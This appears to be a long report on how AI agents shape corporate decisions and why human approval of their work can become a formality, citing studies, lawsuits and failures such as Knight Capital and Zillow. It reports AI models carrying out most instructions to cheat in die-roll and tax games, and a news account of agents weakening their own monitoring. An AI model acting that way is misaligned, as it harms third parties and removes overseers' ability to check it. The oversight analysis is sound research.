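Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how the form of an instruction affects the honesty of the person giving it. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so exaggerating earned them more. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports to train the program, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize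 profit".

About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose training examples and 15% among those who used the dial. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the drop to dishonesty feeling less wrong when people don't have to ask for it explicitly. Somebody who writes a rule has to spell out that a two should become a six, but turning a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine.

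The 15% figure probably overstates the effect, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating to some degree. The participants were also members of the public playing for cents. Still, a target such as quarterly margin is much more like the dial than the rules, because an executive who sets one never has to ask for a specific shortcut, such as leaving oven doors untested.

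In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to human agents and to AI models, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than humans in the die game, and the difference was small in a second game about tax evasion. The agents differed much more in how they responded. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. But a company that replaces a manager with an agent should at least test whether the agent refuses the kinds of instructions that the manager would have refused.

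### Recommendations that instructions can't change

Executives who dislike an agent's shortlist can change it only so far with better instructions, because Park found that commercial models are rigid. The study uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations a model will realistically give under the limits its vendor has trained into it.

In each of the 20 scenarios, one option fits the values that vendors train models to have, and the other serves a different business aim. In one scenario, a food company's tests show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or halt production and find the source. Park gave each model every scenario 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis, and competition. Park counted a reversal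 when a model favoured the option that fits the vendors' values in neutral conditions but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios where it first favoured the vendor-style option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
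| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

A formula gives a rough measure of how hard a model's preference is to reverse. If the model favours an option with probability p in neutral conditions, the smallest shift in its behaviour that brings it to an even split is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)) nats. This is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. A manager who asked each of these three models once would see almost no difference between them, although the 99.9% model is more than five times as far from changing its recommendation as the 90% model.

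The vendor also matters. In scenarios about harm to third parties, GPT reversed in response to 78% of the pressures and Claude in response to 11%. Neither reversed in scenarios about physical safety or honesty. Park's ranking tasks covered five groups and eight business decisions. Before alignment training, Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After it, Llama put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. Both versions were about equally far from treating the five groups alike.

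A financial crisis isn't a good reason to sell food with rising contamination, so a model isn't always wrong to keep its choice under pressure. The untrained Llama also started with weak preferences. In the scenarios where it favoured the vendor-style option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a little pressure was enough to reverse its preference. The pressures were short and the models small, and a detailed brief might well have changed their choices more. The study is better evidence that models have defaults that resist pressure than that they ignore good reasons. Executives who never test for those defaults still can't tell whether an option is missing because it was bad or because the model would never have recommended it.

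### Whether every company gets the same advice

If models share the same defaults, competing companies may be choosing from the same list of options. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, business dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether to automate jobs or use technology to support the people doing them. Over 15,000 simulations, the models usually clustered around the same answer, even though the circumstances varied. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. The researchers think the models favour ideas with fashionable associations, and they named the result "trendslop".

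An experiment by Cody Collier covered far more models but asked everyday questions. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results from 65 models and 127,918 answers. When the models were asked where to invest $10,000, 98% of the answers that named anything named an index fund. Models told to avoid the obvious answer mostly gave the same second choice. An index fund suits most people who reveal nothing else about themselves, so this agreement doesn't show that the advice is bad. Collier also found that the answers changed when the models were given specific details about the asker's situation.

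Other research also suggests that the sameness has limits. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that the same model could give markedly different sustainability assessments depending on the organisational culture described to it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science website, and found that the code had become more alike in its wording but no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged. However, programming contests reward whatever works, and contestants find out quickly. Feedback on corporate strategy is slower and less clear, so a conventional answer can survive for longer.

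The risk therefore seems greatest when an executive asks a broad question and supplies little information that competitors lack. The executive still chooses, but only among moves that rivals are probably considering too. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites recent tests in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to respond to competitors or find a distinctive position. Neely suggests that directors ask what an AI-assisted strategy paper contains that a competitor couldn't have generated that morning.

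### How AI can widen the choice

People draw up narrow lists too. A strategy team might have time to study only five of the twenty acquisition targets. If it picked those five at random and the chief executive chose the best, she would get 17.5 million dollars on average. If the agent studies all twenty and applies her criteria correctly, its shortlist includes the company worth 20 million. If it misunderstands her criteria, its shortlist is no better than random and she gets 15.75 million on average. An agent that makes only honest mistakes therefore gives her a better average result than the team if it understands her criteria more than about 41% of the time.

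There is evidence that AI increases the number and quality of options. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes a comparison in which one person working with AI often outperformed a human crowd on overall quality, strategic viability and financial value. The crowd scored higher on novelty, and most of the unusual ideas came from people working without AI. That trade-off may suit a company that needs a sound plan better than one looking for a market nobody else has noticed.

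*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports a trial with 305 MBA students. Those who had AI help produced more alternatives, but their alternatives were less strategically focused if they used the AI while still defining the problem. This didn't happen when the AI helped only with generating and evaluating ideas. The researchers suggest that an early AI answer anchors how people understand the problem, which limits what they look for afterwards. The trial didn't follow any company to see whether its decisions turned out better.

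Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, but that having a chief executive ask a language model for the company's next move is not the way to get there.

### What executives can do about it

Written constraints are the simplest remedy, and they work best when they are specific. Köbis and colleagues added several kinds of warning to requests for cheating. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made little difference to most of the models in the die game. The most effective message expressly prohibited misreporting die rolls, and it worked best at the end of the user's own request. An instruction to "act responsibly" is therefore likely to achieve less for the appliance maker than "do not reduce endurance testing", but somebody has to think of endurance testing beforehand.

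Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests a remedy that needs less foresight: dividing up jobs by how well the company can measure them. The margin agent could negotiate prices for steel and packaging, where margin captures most of what matters, while people keep decisions about testing and product lines. Constraints can remove an option from an agent's list, but Park's results suggest that they can't reliably add one that the model's training disfavours. A company that has tested an agent's defaults also needs to test them again whenever the vendor updates the model.

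Competing advisers are a more expensive remedy. Park cites Dewatripont and Tirole's (1999) argument that advocates select their evidence but opposing advocates keep each other in check. Two AI models may not be opposed enough for this to work. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts could make a model's individual ideas more novel, yet ideas from different vendors' models still clustered, mostly around digital technology. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, found that single AI evaluations of business models were often inconsistent and biased, but combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Averaging reduces random errors but leaves any that the models share. Giving the advisers conflicting assignments probably helps more, so that one argues for the purchase and another has to find a better option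 outside the shortlist.

Asking people to draft before they use AI has the most direct support, because the MBA trial varied when AI came in. Çelebi reports a suggestion from the study of executives that a team might instead start with an AI assessment and then debate it, but that experiment did not test the two together. Directors could write down what they mean by a stronger position, which criteria matter most, and two or three companies of their own choosing before they see any AI output. This takes time and requires people who still know the market well enough to have ideas about it.

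The chief executive can also look at the companies the agent rejected. Suppose it has steered her towards the company worth 11 million dollars. Nine of the seventeen rejected companies are better. If she picks two of the seventeen at random and studies them properly, she has a 79% chance of finding at least one that she prefers to everything on the shortlist. To do this she needs the full list of twenty, preferably from another source, because the agent could have left companies off that list too.

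## Why human approval can become a formality

A company can require a person to approve each decision before it is carried out, even when an agent has shaped the goal and the shortlist. A person then still performs the step Fama and Jensen call ratification, but this protects the company only if that person would notice a bad decision and reject it. Decades of research on people who supervise machines suggest that they often wouldn't, especially when the machine is usually right.

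### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it usually works. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of investigating and judging for oneself. Suppose a manager at the kitchen appliance maker approves the orders that purchasing agents propose. She is complacent if she stops opening the suppliers' quotes because the last 500 orders were fine. She shows automation bias if she opens a quote, sees that the steel is oddly expensive, and approves the order anyway because the agent rated it good value. She also shows it if she reads that a supplier is close to bankruptcy but does nothing because the agent hasn't raised a warning.

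*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias and explains both by how people divide their attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, as happens during most of an executive's day. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. So a company may not gain much from a course on critical thinking or from requiring a second signature.

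Much of this research used flight simulators and similar monitoring tasks. An executive reading a proposal has more time than a pilot, so the effects may differ in size for executives.

Past success makes both problems worse. A manager who has approved 500 orders that seemed good has decent evidence that the next one is fine, so it's reasonable for her to check it less. But some of that evidence is unreliable. If she didn't check an order and nobody complained, she remembers it as a success, even if the company overpaid. As she checks less, she catches fewer mistakes, and the agent's record looks better to her.

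### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents make 400 decisions a day that need approval, such as orders, discounts and refunds, and that reviewing one properly takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 40 hours a day, which is full-time work for five people. An executive with two hours a day to spare can give each decision 18 seconds, or review 20 properly and approve the other 380 unread.

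The number of bad decisions that get through depends on how often the agents are wrong and how many of their errors she catches.

| Agents' error rate | Bad decisions a day | Get through if she catches 90% | Get through if she catches 50% | Get through if she catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

More reliable agents can lead to more bad decisions if the executive who approves their work becomes less attentive. Suppose she reviews 400 decisions a day from agents that are wrong 5% of the time, and catches 90% of the errors. She approves 2 bad decisions a day. If the company switches to agents that are wrong 1% of the time, and she relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors, she approves 3.6 bad decisions a day, or 900 over 250 working days. With the new agents, she approves fewer bad decisions than before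 only if she still catches more than half of the errors.

When errors are rarer, her objections are also less likely to be right. Suppose she catches half of the errors but also objects to 5% of the good decisions. When the agents are wrong 5% of the time, she objects to 29 decisions a day and is right about 10 of them. When they are wrong 1% of the time, she objects to about 22 and is right about 2. At 0.1%, only about one objection in a hundred is right. Somebody has to spend time looking into each objection, so she and her colleagues learn, correctly, that her objections are usually mistaken. She will probably then object less often and so catch fewer errors.

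### Better AI and the effort people put in

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this problem and tests the model on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter can accept an AI system's verdict on a candidate without effort, or investigate and find the right answer for certain. Suppose she values a right decision at 1 and avoiding the effort of investigating at 0.1. She will then investigate only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she investigates every candidate and makes no mistakes. If a new version is right 92% of the time, she stops investigating, and the share of correct decisions falls from 100% to 92%.

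Her payoff rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92, but her employer is worse off because it bears the losses from bad hires and doesn't benefit from the effort she saves. The chief executive in Aghion and Tirole's model also checked less when her agent improved, but she was weighing her own losses against her own effort. An employee who reviews an agent's work for somebody else has even less reason to check.

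For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each 44 job applications for a software engineering post. The recruiters had to decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI systems, and recruiters with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

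| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% system took about ten seconds longer over each application than those with the 85% system, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. However, recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those with no AI. So the experiment showed that a mediocre AI makes people work harder, not that a good one makes them less careful.

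The effect on accuracy is less certain, since the gap between 75% and 74% could easily be chance. On a ten-point score that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better by about 0.2 points, which is borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more confident in the result about time. He also notes that the recruiters were given differently worded descriptions of the two systems. For example, one was said to have performed "very well" in the past and the other "well", so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

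In Collins, the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Taken at face value, these averages imply that recruiters overrode the AI on 26 of every 100 applications. They corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and reversed about 18 of its 85 correct verdicts. These figures are rough, because the same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe. The recruiters were using their authority, but the company would have hired better people if they had accepted the AI's verdicts.

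Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms, mostly in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these demands with the research and concluded that people mostly can't meet them. People are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. The rules against solely automated decisions are the weakest, because an organisation can satisfy their wording by adding a person who approves everything.

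Green's second objection is that such policies give a false sense of security. Officials become more willing to adopt a flawed algorithm because they expect a person to catch its mistakes, and vendors and policymakers face less blame when the person doesn't. A company's board might likewise accept a riskier agent because a manager signs off on each decision, and then blame the manager when something goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn that reviewers can end up responsible for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

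Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as which defendants will reoffend, where the algorithm has most of the relevant information. An executive often knows things that an agent doesn't, such as that a lawsuit is about to become public, and her overrides are probably most valuable in those cases. She is less likely to improve on the agent's decision by briefly reviewing the same spreadsheet.

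### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies record who approved what, so researchers can see how review changes when AI increases the amount of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, by which time the company had roughly reached its target.

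The number of requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. The share of requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without writing anything stayed at about half. AI reviewers covered 19% of requests at the start and 84% by the end.

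People reviewed more requests in total, but the number of requests grew faster, so the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end. People had commented on about 39 of the original 100, and they commented on about 65 of the 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and developers weren't unusually likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. AI-written code also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, so reviewers weren't just approving it automatically. But these short-term measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that has become hard to maintain. The company may have correctly judged that much of its code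 didn't need a human reviewer, or it may have built up problems that nobody has found yet.

### How rent-setting software discouraged overrides

Reviewers also approve more when rejecting takes more work. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The US government sued the company in 2024, alleging that the software helped competing landlords align their rents. RealPage later settled without admitting guilt, so the following account consists of allegations, though many include quotes from the company's documents and its customers' messages.

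Each morning, a landlord's property manager reviewed RealPage's recommended rent for every floor plan and chose whether to accept it, keep the previous day's rent or set a different one. She could accept all the recommendations at once, but she had to reject them one at a time and give a business reason for each. Preferring another price wasn't reason enough. Her rejections went to a RealPage adviser, and if the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to her boss. A manager with twelve floor plans who spent five minutes justifying each rejection would need an hour to reject every recommendation, but only seconds to accept them all.

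The software could also accept rent changes itself. By default, its auto-accept function approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent of $2,000 could reach $2,160 within a week without anyone approving it. RealPage instructed staff to make sure new customers had the function on. If a landlord refused, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it would accept no changes. The advisers would then only have to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

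RealPage counted a rent recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The government took this as evidence that the software influenced managers even when they rejected its advice.

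That inference is plausible, but the wider bands are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because rents don't usually change much overnight. If a typical recommendation was 2% above the previous day's rent, a manager who ignored the software and left the rent unchanged would still be within 2.5% of the recommendation. Measuring the software's influence would require knowing what rents managers would have set without its advice.

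The manager also controlled only part of the price. After she set the rent for a floor plan, the software adjusted it for each apartment and lease length, partly using competitors' private data. It did this even if she had rejected its recommendation, so a landlord that rejected every recommendation still didn't fully control its rents.

In November 2025 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the settlement would bar RealPage from requiring customers to accept its recommendations, and auto-accept would have to work within limits set by the user. The news site Common Dreams reports that the company emphasised it would pay no financial penalty.

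RealPage had a commercial interest in getting its recommendations accepted. A company that builds its own agents could create the same imbalance by accident if reviewers can approve with a single button but have to fill in a form to reject. It could correct this by asking reviewers to justify a random sample of their approvals too.

### A founder who pressed OK

Tiredness can also turn approval into a formality, even when nothing makes it hard to reject the work. *'I thought I was in control'* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the example of Xiankun Wu, founder of the startup Kuse, who spoke at a Fortune conference in Macau in December 2026. Wu had delegated many tasks to AI agents, became "very tired of reviewing all the results", and got into the habit of just pressing OK. When the company asked its AI for notes on employees, Wu appeared in them as the company's bottleneck. That was probably accurate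 if the aim was to get through as much work as possible, because a person who reads everything will usually be the slowest step.

Wu's account is an anecdote from someone who sells agents. Kuse markets an AI "employee" to more than 200 companies, and a story about agents that produce more work than the boss can read also helps advertise the product. Ganglani mentions no particular bad decision that got through. The account is still of some interest because sellers of AI employees have no obvious reason to admit that they have lost control of them.

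At the same conference, a Cisco executive said that the company had given each of its 90,000 employees a personal agent, and that a human must always be accountable for what an agent does. Such a rule establishes who takes the blame, but being accountable for agents' work did not stop Wu from pressing OK.

### Telling a good agent from an inattentive reviewer

A manager who approves 98% of an agent's decisions may have stopped reading them, or she may read every one carefully and find that the agent is nearly always right. The approval rate and the number of approvals without comment are the same in both cases, so a company has to test the reviewer and the agent separately to find out which is true.

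The company can test a manager who reviews decisions by adding some it knows to be bad, making sure they can't take effect, and counting how many she rejects. Airports do something similar with X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags. Planting two errors a day among 400 decisions would give 20 in two working weeks. If the manager misses all 20, the company can be 95% confident that she catches fewer than 14% of errors like these. If she catches ten, her true rate is probably between 27% and 73%, so the company would need to plant more errors to get a precise figure. It also has to count how many good decisions she rejects, because a manager who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

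Errors planted to test a reviewer need to resemble the agent's own. A reviewer can easily spot an order for 40,000 door hinges instead of 4,000, but an agent's real mistakes tend to look reasonable. If the planted errors are too obvious, the company will overestimate how attentive its reviewer is.

To test the agent, the company can have a second person review a random sample of approved decisions. The second reviewer gets the original material and the full six minutes, but isn't told what the agent recommended or that anyone approved it. Reviewing a hundred decisions takes ten hours. If the second reviewer would have rejected one of them, the agent is probably good, but if they would have rejected fifteen, the original reviewers have been missing a problem. This test is poor at finding rare errors. If 1% of approved decisions are bad, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of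 them.

The two tests together are much more informative than either alone.

| | Blind review finds few bad decisions | Blind review finds many bad decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer catches most planted errors** | The agent is good and the reviewer is paying attention | The planted errors are too easy, or the two reviewers have different standards |
| **Reviewer misses most planted errors** | The agent is good, but the reviewer probably wouldn't notice if it got worse | The agent makes mistakes and the reviewer approves them |

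As with measuring congruence, boards make too few big decisions for either test to work well. Nobody can send directors 20 fake acquisitions to review, but someone could put a deliberate flaw in a draft paper, such as a forecast that counts the same sales twice, and tell the directors about it before they vote. One or two such tests a year wouldn't produce a reliable catch rate, though a board that missed both flaws would learn that its reviews can miss such errors.

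### Which remedies help, and how much

There is less evidence about remedies than about the problem. Researchers regard occasionally handing the task back to the person as a well-established remedy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists it among the known ways to prevent complacency and presents a computer model that reproduces the effect. The purchasing manager might place the orders herself every Friday, which would also help her keep that skill. But the effect was established with people monitoring automated systems, and it may not be as strong in an office.

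In Dell'Acqua's experiment, making the AI less impressive led people to spend ten more seconds on each application, with at most a small gain in accuracy. Dell'Acqua suggests designing AI to keep people engaged, which would be better than deliberately using a worse system. Collins proposes the easier step of keeping the good AI and describing it in the more modest words that came with the weaker one, a combination the experiment didn't test.

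Giving reviewers more information from the agent is a popular remedy, but Zheng and colleagues note that explanations and confidence scores haven't reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. In their view, approval has substance only if the reviewer can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. A reviewer can't do all of that in 18 seconds, however the screen is designed.

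In the recruiting experiment, removing the recruiters would have improved accuracy the most, raising correct decisions from 74% to 85%. When the agent is more accurate and the reviewer has no extra information, as in that task, a company loses little by replacing individual approvals with bulk checks of the agent's results. It does give up the ability to refuse a particular decision, and it should do so knowingly instead of keeping an approval step that nobody relies on.

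That leaves more time for the decisions where a person can add something. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends matching oversight to the task, with tighter control over actions that people can't undo, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than over drafts. Suppose that 20 of the 400 daily decisions carry half of the money at risk. If the executive spends her two hours on those 20 and catches 90% of their errors, she protects 45% of the money at risk. If she gives all 400 decisions 18 seconds each and catches 10% of the errors, she protects 10%. He et al. also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track what people no longer review.

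The executive herself should set the rule for choosing those 20, because an agent that misjudges an order may also misjudge its risk. She can also fill a few of the 20 places with decisions picked at random from the other 380.

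## Whether people can stop the agents and take decisions back

A bad decision does less harm if the company can reverse it, whether the board approved it carelessly or never saw it. A stop button helps with only one part of this, stopping the agents involved. People first have to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is, and afterwards they have to run the operation without the agents and repair the damage.

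Suppose the appliance maker's pricing agent misreads a currency change and starts selling ovens in Brazil for $40 less than they cost to make. At 500 ovens a day, the company loses $20,000 a day. The problem shows up in the sales figures after ten days. Staff take three more days to trace it to the agent and another day to get the agent switched off, so the company loses $280,000. An instant stop button would have saved $20,000 of that, while a daily alert for ovens sold below cost would have saved $180,000 because staff would have started looking nine days earlier. Once the agent is off, somebody has to set prices by hand, and customers keep the ovens they bought below cost.

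People may fail to notice a problem because the agents compile the figures, or because the person who approves their decisions has stopped reading them. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants, warns that a control system can correct for a developing failure until the failure is beyond control. A purchasing agent might hide a supplier's failure by buying more from the others until they run out too. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them.

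People who notice a problem may not know which agent caused it, especially if one agent acted on another's output. They may lack the authority to stop that agent, or fear the consequences of stopping it. The employees who used to do its work may have left. Some damage is also permanent. For example, a distributor with a signed contract doesn't have to release the company from it.

It can be better to stop agents before investigating a suspected problem, although people naturally want to understand it first. Suppose staff suspect that the purchasing agents are ordering the wrong steel. Finding out will take an afternoon, during which a real fault would cost $200,000. Stopping the agents needlessly would cost $10,000 in late orders. Stopping first is then better if the chance of a real fault is above about 5%. Near that threshold, about 19 in 20 stops will be unnecessary, so a company that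 blames people for false alarms will get too few stops.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, failed at nearly every step on the morning of 1 August 2012. Its older software followed fixed rules, unlike a current AI agent, but the record of what happened is unusually detailed. It comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) case against the company. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

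Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. To prepare the system for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code used a counter to stop sending smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old code still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old code on.

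When the market opened, orders for the new service switched on the old code on the eighth server. That code kept sending small orders without counting what it had already bought or sold, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million a minute.

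Starting at 8:01, an hour and a half before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that identified an error in the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their screen didn't show the limit, and nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The account also held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

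Knight's staff tried to diagnose the problem while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to make the same mistake as the eighth. Going back to the previous version is a standard remedy for faulty software, but here it made things worse. The company had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

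The missing safeguards were ordinary. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, and the SEC concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. According to the trade publication Finextra, investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, another trading firm.

No person could have approved or refused those trades one at a time. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advises relying on an automatic response, and not building the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The appliance maker's agents are unlikely to make 1,500 purchases a second, but they could commit a month's budget during one board meeting. An hourly spending limit would contain that if it is in software the agents can't change and it actually blocks orders.

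### How Zillow left a business it had automated

Zillow, a US property website, had much more time to react and still lost heavily. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold houses, using software to forecast prices. This software was also older automation, with a much narrower job than a current agent has. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow Offers had lost about $304 million in the third quarter, after paying more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. That quarter it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032.

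Zillow could easily stop buying houses, because it only had to stop signing contracts. It was harder to notice that it was overpaying, because a company learns this for certain only when it sells a house, perhaps months later, and Zillow was buying more than three houses for each one it sold. Repairing the damage took longest. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow had 7,000 houses left to sell for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. Zillow expected to need several quarters to wind down its home-buying business, and planned to cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400.

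It is unclear how much of this the software caused. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company anticipated. The market had changed fast. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures showing that annual growth in the number of houses sold, among those priced between $250,000 and $500,000, fell from 48% in May to about 3%. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead.

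But managers decided how many houses to buy on the strength of those forecasts and how much capital to risk. Barton also said that expanding the business further would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile, a judgement about risk that can't be read off a price forecast. Zillow had blamed a backlog of renovations and limited capacity when it paused buying in October. Both explanations may be true, but neither shows how often staff adjusted the software's figure before making an offer. They do suggest that the software supplied unreliable forecasts, while managers chose how much to risk on them and later chose to stop.

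Zillow's managers could therefore still reverse their strategy, though doing so was expensive. It helped that they could close Zillow Offers instead of having to run it by hand. Zillow still had its website, and Barton said that Zillow Offers had served only a small portion of its customers. A manufacturer can't give up purchasing in the same way, because if it stops its purchasing agents, somebody else has to buy its materials.

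### Whether people can still do the work

Bainbridge explained why a person who has to take over from an automated system may struggle. Operators who only monitor an automated plant gradually lose the skills they used when they ran it by hand. They usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than normal. They also don't know enough about what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran a process manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how it was behaving. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on minimal information.

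Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the experience of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had learned the work by doing it. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but these problems persisted.

Medicine provides some evidence that experienced people get worse at a task when AI usually helps them with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after.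 The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

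A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

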